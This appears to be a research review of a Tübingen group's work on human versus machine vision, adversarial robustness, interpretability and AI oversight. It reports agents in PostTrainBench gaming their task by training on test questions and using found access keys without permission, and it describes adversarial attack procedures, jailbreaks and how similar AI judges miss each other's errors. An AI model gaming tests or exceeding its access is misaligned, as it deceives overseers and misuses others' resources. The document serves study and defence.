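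The problem also affects Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict primate brain activity and behaviour. Part of its score is based on the group's human data. On error consistency, a version of CLIP came first, but any of the other nine models in the top ten could have been second. Klein and colleagues had to estimate this uncertainty indirectly because Brain-Score had not kept the models' individual answers.

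For future studies, they recommend at least 1,000 trials for each person or model and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. The ideal accuracy is 50%, but people lose motivation when a task is too hard, so 75% is a compromise. More data of this kind could settle many close comparisons between models.

### Whether networks should see as people do

Even a precise score may not show that a network sees as people do. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) disputed the common claim that deep networks are the best models of human vision. Supporters cite the networks' accuracy and how well they predict human errors and brain activity. But shape and texture usually go together in ordinary photographs, so a network that relies on texture can predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape. Bowers and colleagues wanted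 researchers to stop competing for the best predictions and build models that explain psychological experiments, in which the experimenter changes one thing at a time to test a hypothesis.

Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agreed that some claims about networks were exaggerated, and that networks relied too much on local features and remained vulnerable to adversarial examples. But they called such differences a "snapshot in time", because some newer networks matched people on distorted images and had a similar shape bias. They added that for many of the psychological tasks that networks fail, no traditional model that works from actual images succeeds either. They thought a good model should both predict and explain.

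Bethge signed *Let's move forward* (DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, 2023), a stronger defence of benchmarks. DiCarlo and colleagues argued that building separate models for separate phenomena would fragment the field, and that Brain-Score was already adding new comparisons with people. Responding to the commentaries, Bowers and colleagues denied that they wanted to abandon networks. They objected to playing down the networks' failures, and held that the purpose of models should be to explain vision rather than predict data.

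Later tests give both sides some support. For *MindSet* (2026), Biscione, Montero and colleagues, including Bowers, prepared images for 30 psychological experiments and tried 15 networks on nine of them. Most of these networks had high Brain-Score results, and two were at the top of the ranking. Like people, the networks treated partly hidden shapes as if they continued behind the object in front. But they consistently failed to show the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, and they lacked people's sensitivity to the relations between an object's parts. People recognised more than 90% of the altered drawings used in three of the tests, and every network recognised far fewer. These were first tests, and the team expects that someone could build networks to pass many of them, but the results show that a high benchmark score does not guarantee human-like vision.

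Progress in AI has not steadily closed the gap either. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared networks' accuracy on ImageNet with how well they predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual systems. The predictions improved as accuracy rose to about 70%, then got worse as it rose further. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that outperformed people on ImageNet, predicted the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

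The team found a similar reversal in a game in which people marked the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising it. As networks became very accurate, the parts they used became less like the ones people had marked. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023), an earlier reply to Bowers, describes a network that used the grass to recognise a hare, while people looked at its head. Linsley and Serre blamed the training data and objectives, and found that training networks on people's marks brought the networks closer to people. This supports Wichmann and colleagues' view that the differences are not permanent, but suggests that greater accuracy alone will not remove them.

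Some apparent differences between people and networks come from the design of the experiments, as Funke, Borowski and colleagues, including Brendel and Bethge, warned in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2021). Earlier researchers had found the smallest pieces of photographs that people could still recognise. Trimming these slightly more made them unrecognisable to people but had much less effect on networks. But the researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. When Funke and colleagues searched for the smallest pieces that a network could recognise, its performance also dropped sharply after slightly more trimming. They also warned against assuming that a mechanism sufficient for a task is necessary for it.

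Whether human likeness is a sensible goal depends on the network's purpose. A model of human vision should make human mistakes, including falling for illusions. A network that reads medical scans need not, and may do better by using information that people miss. Hermann and colleagues noted that adversarial examples may exploit features that indicate the right answer but that people cannot see. Gavrikov and Keuper found that networks able to use some very fine detail, which looks like noise to people, generally did better on both ordinary and altered images, though not against adversarial attacks. But even the network that used this detail most could classify only about 9% of images from it alone.

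The useful clues also vary with the task. Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests on other kinds of images and found that networks for medical images depended more on colour, while networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture. The colour of a tissue sample can help with diagnosis, and fields or housing estates often have a distinctive texture but no fixed outline. Pushing such networks to prefer shape, as people do, could make them worse at their tasks.

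There are still practical reasons to want some resemblance. Hermann and colleagues pointed out that users often assume a vision system works like their own eyes, and so misjudge when it will fail. They also warned against blindly making networks agree with people, because human judgements contain biases that engineers should keep out. For a practical tool, a better test of an unfamiliar clue is whether it still works on data from new places. In the pneumonia study, people could see the metal token that helped a network recognise the hospital, but the clue did not keep working on data from elsewhere.

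## What robustness, interpretability and alignment research took over

Evidence that a group influenced another field can come from researchers in that field using its methods, citing its work or recruiting its members. Use of a method is the strongest evidence because the later work depends on it. A citation may be only a courtesy, and a recruit may change subject. Use by outsiders is stronger evidence than use by the group, but in interpretability and alignment, much of the clearest reuse has come from Tübingen, where the group is based.

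### Tests for defences against adversarial examples

To measure how well a network resists adversarial examples, researchers would ideally find the smallest change to each image that makes the network get it wrong. For an image $x$ and a change $\delta$, with $d$ measuring the distance between two images, this is

$$\rho(x) = \min_{\delta}\, d(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that the network misclassifies } x+\delta$$

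The average of $\rho(x)$ over many images measures the network's robustness. In practice nobody can find the true minimum, so researchers use attacks, which are programs that search for a small change. A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, recommended running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change that any of them found. This was difficult because the code for many attacks was missing or worked with only one software framework, and versions of the same attack differed in their details. Foolbox offered more than 15 attacks that worked the same way with six frameworks. Users chose a model, an attack, a definition of failure and a measure of distance, and the attacks tuned their own main settings. Rauber and colleagues also asked users to report all these choices and the software version, since an update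 could change the results. An earlier package, CleverHans, supported fewer frameworks and definitions of failure.

Most attacks then relied on gradients, which describe how a network's output changes as each pixel changes. A defence can hide the gradients without making the network any harder to fool. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoids this problem because it needs only the network's final answer. Given a photograph of a cat, it works as follows:

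1. Start with an image that the network does not classify as a cat, such as random noise.
2. Take a small random step that keeps the image equally far from the photograph. Discard the step if the network now answers "cat".
3. Otherwise, take a small step towards the photograph, and again keep it only if the network's answer is still wrong.
4. Repeat until no further progress is possible.

The image looks more and more like the original cat while the network keeps misclassifying it. The program also adjusts its step size so that about half of the random steps succeed.

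The attack did almost as well as methods that use the network's internals. On 250 ImageNet photographs, the median squared change per pixel needed to fool ResNet-50 was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini-Wagner attack, two strong gradient-based methods. Brendel and colleagues also used the attack on two commercial models that recognised brands and celebrities, without access to the models' internals. Its main drawback was that it had to submit a very large number of images to the network.

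Better attacks did not help if the people proposing a defence used them badly. In February 2019, nine researchers from Google Brain, MIT and Tübingen published guidelines for testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). Nicholas Carlini of Google Brain contributed the most. Brendel and Rauber were the fourth and fifth authors, in an order based on contribution. These were some of the main requests:

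| What a defence paper should do | Problem this helps to catch |
|---|---|
| State the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities | Claims too vague to test |
| Design attacks against this particular defence, assuming the attacker knows how it works | Defences that stop only existing attacks |
| Allow larger and larger changes until the network is reduced to guessing | Attacks that are not working properly |
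| Include attacks that do not use gradients | Defences that only hide the gradients |
| Report accuracy on unaltered images | Defences that spoil ordinary performance |
| Release the code and the trained model | Mistakes that the defence's designers missed |

The guidelines recommended the Boundary Attack for tests without gradients and named Foolbox and CleverHans as useful software. They gave three reasons to study adversarial examples: security, worst-case reliability, and the gap between human and machine abilities, which was the Tübingen group's own interest. Carlini and colleagues warned against following the checklist mindlessly, because a completely ineffective defence could still pass it.

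*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up that Brendel co-wrote, confirmed this warning. According to the paper, almost no defences faced attacks designed specifically against them in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. The team still got past all 13 recent defences it examined and reduced their accuracy far below what had been claimed. One of these defences kept only the strongest responses in each layer of the network. Even a tiny change to the image then made the output jump, which left the gradients useless to attackers without making the network secure. Researchers had often tested a new defence with an attack that defeated an earlier one, without adapting the attack. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this adaptation always needs careful human work and cannot be automated.

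### What robustness researchers use now

The usual robustness test today is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who worked in Tübingen but outside Bethge's group, introduced it in 2020. RobustBench, which publicly ranks robust networks, uses it to score entries. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models in just one RobustBench ranking, which uses the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset.

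*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack's popularity as a response to the 2019 guidelines, because AutoAttack combines varied attacks and automatically checks that they have finished their search. Crediting the guidelines with changing what researchers do is stronger evidence of influence than a passing mention. But a fixed set of attacks follows only part of the advice, which also included designing attacks against each defence.

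AutoAttack also tests each network at a single size of change, chosen in advance. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Frontiers* that this makes the rankings of defences unstable. When they varied the size, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under one common measure of distance. They instead combined several attacks to search for the smallest change that fools the network on each image, which is also what Foolbox was built to find. They tested these combinations on 13 networks that they had not used to choose them. The largest combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 to 13 of these networks, depending on the measure of distance.

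Most of the attack programs in that study came from a different software library, and the Boundary Attack was not among them. However, the combinations for three of the four distance measures included Fast Minimum-Norm, an attack that Brendel developed with three of the study's authors in 2021. A method from the group is therefore still in use, although partly by its creators.

Foolbox still has users but is no longer developed much. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, listed 13,827 monthly downloads, and the latest version was more than two years old. Download counts include automatic installations, so probably far fewer researchers use it.

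Many researchers have moved on to language models, where the older tests are harder to apply. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compared attacks on image networks with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. Attacks on image networks have clear limits on how much the image can change and a clear definition of success, whereas a jailbreak can be any text, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Automated searches also found weaker jailbreaks than human experts did, so a defence that withstands automated searches may still be insecure.

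Two of the four authors, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had worked with Brendel on the earlier advice. Rando and colleagues added that even resistance to small changes in images remained largely unsolved. The guidelines improved how researchers test defences but did not lead to a general defence that works.

### Whether feature visualisations help people

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a network. One popular method, feature visualisation, synthesises an image that strongly excites one unit. Researchers then guess from the image what the unit responds to. Even a striking image may not help them predict how the unit will behave.

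In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well example images help people predict what excites a unit in a neural network. The team, which included Geirhos, Bethge and Brendel, used psychophysical methods that the group had already applied to object recognition. Participants saw images that excited a unit of GoogLeNet strongly and others that excited it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The reference images were either synthetic images or ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the team had intended the photographs as a simple baseline.

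Ten people took part in the main experiment. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The 23 people in a second experiment showed the same advantage. With only one reference image, they chose correctly 65% of the time with synthetic images and 73% of the time with photographs. Experts on neural networks did no better than other people. Photographs also did better on units picked for having especially clear visualisations, so the advantage was not due to a poor choice of units.

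Feature visualisations therefore contain useful information, but less than a much simpler method provides. The task was also easy by design, because the new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least. Someone who can tell these apart may still not know how the unit responds to more typical images.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the experiment to nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Larger networks might have been easier to understand because they have more units and could give each feature its own. Larger training datasets might also have helped. In the group's 2021 study, some models trained on very large datasets made more human-like mistakes, as measured by error consistency, perhaps because they relied on features that people also use.

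More than 1,900 people recruited online gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. People scored around 80% on every network when they had photographs as references, and their scores fell sharply when the team used photographs that excited the units less strongly. Networks that behaved more like people on the group's benchmark were no easier to understand.

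Training a network to resist adversarial examples made its feature visualisations more helpful, although photographs still worked much better. This is a modest practical link between robustness and interpretability. The study covered only individual units in fairly small networks, so larger networks could still be easier to understand by other methods, such as studying groups of units together.

Geirhos, Zimmermann, Brendel and others had already raised a more basic problem in "Don't trust your eyes". They built networks whose feature visualisations showed patterns unrelated to how the units responded to ordinary images. Zimmermann and colleagues cite the paper to show that feature visualisation is not guaranteed to be reliable. It proves that feature visualisations can mislead, but doesn't establish how often they do so in networks that nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and co-author Been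 Kim have since worked together on inventing words for concepts that AI models use but people have no name for.

These studies are evidence that the method was reused, but mainly by the people who developed it. The group brought its experiments with human observers to interpretability, where researchers had often judged explanations by how convincing they looked. The Brendel Lab's listed research still includes testing where popular visualisation methods succeed or fail.

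### From error consistency to the oversight of language models

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers and to produce training data for them, because human experts are slow and expensive. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, however, one may fail to detect another's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) introduced a measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), to study this risk.

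CAPA builds directly on error consistency, which records only whether each answer is right or wrong. Two models that give different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question therefore count as agreeing. Error consistency also ignores how confident the models are. CAPA instead uses the probability that each model gives to every option. For a set $D$ of questions, the observed agreement is

$$c_{obs} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

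Here $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$ of question $x$. The result is the chance that they would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that they give to the right answers. If every question has $n$ options, the agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{exp} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

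The second term is smaller than in error consistency, because two models that are both wrong will often choose different wrong options. CAPA then combines the two terms the same way error consistency does.

Suppose two fully confident models each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and 25 of the 40 questions each gets wrong are the same. Error consistency is 0.38 whichever wrong answers they give. CAPA is 0.49 if they give the same wrong answer to all 25 shared questions, but 0.23 if they do so on only 10.

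Goel and colleagues first tested whether models are biased as judges. Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, one large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be right, compared with 67% for a Llama model. But the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

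Part of the correlation arises because better models resemble good judges and also deserve higher scores. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. The remaining correlation probably arises because judges accept answers containing mistakes they would make themselves. Choosing a judge from a different company may therefore not be enough to avoid the bias.

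The second test concerned weak-to-strong training, in which a larger model learns from answers supplied by a smaller one. Researchers use this to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. Gains were larger where the two models made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the team controlled for the difference in accuracy between the models.

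The larger models apparently learned something new from the smaller models that trained them, although weak-to-strong training is usually thought to bring out knowledge the larger model already has. To test the usual explanation, the team also trained the larger models on the correct answers. Of the questions that the smaller model got right but these versions still got wrong, the larger models trained by smaller ones answered 42.2% correctly.

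Finally, the team compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The team grouped models of similar accuracy, which reduces the distortion that unequal accuracies cause in error consistency. The trend was stronger in models post-trained to follow instructions, but its cause remains unclear.

These results suggest that AI oversight could become less reliable just as people come to depend on it more. But they are correlations, and Goel and colleagues note that proving causation would require a way to make models less similar without making them less capable. The measure also needs questions with a fixed set of answers, while most real use of language models involves free text.

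CAPA is the clearest example of alignment research reusing one of the group's methods. It is not fully independent evidence, because several of its authors, including Bethge, work in Tübingen. But Shashwat Goel conceived the project and proposed the measure, while Bethge gave feedback and advice. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports AI safety research, helped to fund Bethge's and Ameya Prabhu's work on CAPA and has also funded Brendel's research. This funding shows that people concerned with AI safety thought the research was relevant, but it does not show that the results changed the field.

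### Shortcuts, wrong goals and gamed tests

Shortcut learning resembles two problems that alignment researchers study. One is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. For example, an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lies at the end of the level may learn to run to the end rather than to the coin, and still do so when the coin is somewhere else. The training examples fit both the intended rule and a simpler one, as they did for the network that told stars from moons by their location.

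A classifier that relies on a shortcut usually just gives wrong answers when conditions change, but an agent with the wrong goal may still plan well and overcome obstacles, which could make it more dangerous than an agent that simply fails.

The other problem is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Reward hacking results from a flaw in how the designers measure success, so it can occur even when conditions stay the same. Out-of-distribution tests, the group's main remedy for shortcuts, may therefore miss it. For example, an agent that copies test answers will score well on any test whose answers it can find.

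Bethge's recent work includes examples of agents gaming the tasks they were set. In PostTrainBench, a 2026 benchmark in which agents train language models without human help, some agents trained their models on the test questions. Others downloaded a model that someone else had already trained, or used access keys they came across to generate data without permission. Gaming a task is different from learning an unreliable visual clue, as a network might. The similarity between the two ideas is not evidence that alignment researchers took theirs from Tübingen, since people can notice the same kind of failure independently.

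It is easier to establish that people from the group moved into alignment research. Zimmermann, who worked on both feature-visualisation experiments and the later version of Foolbox, now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, according to MATS.
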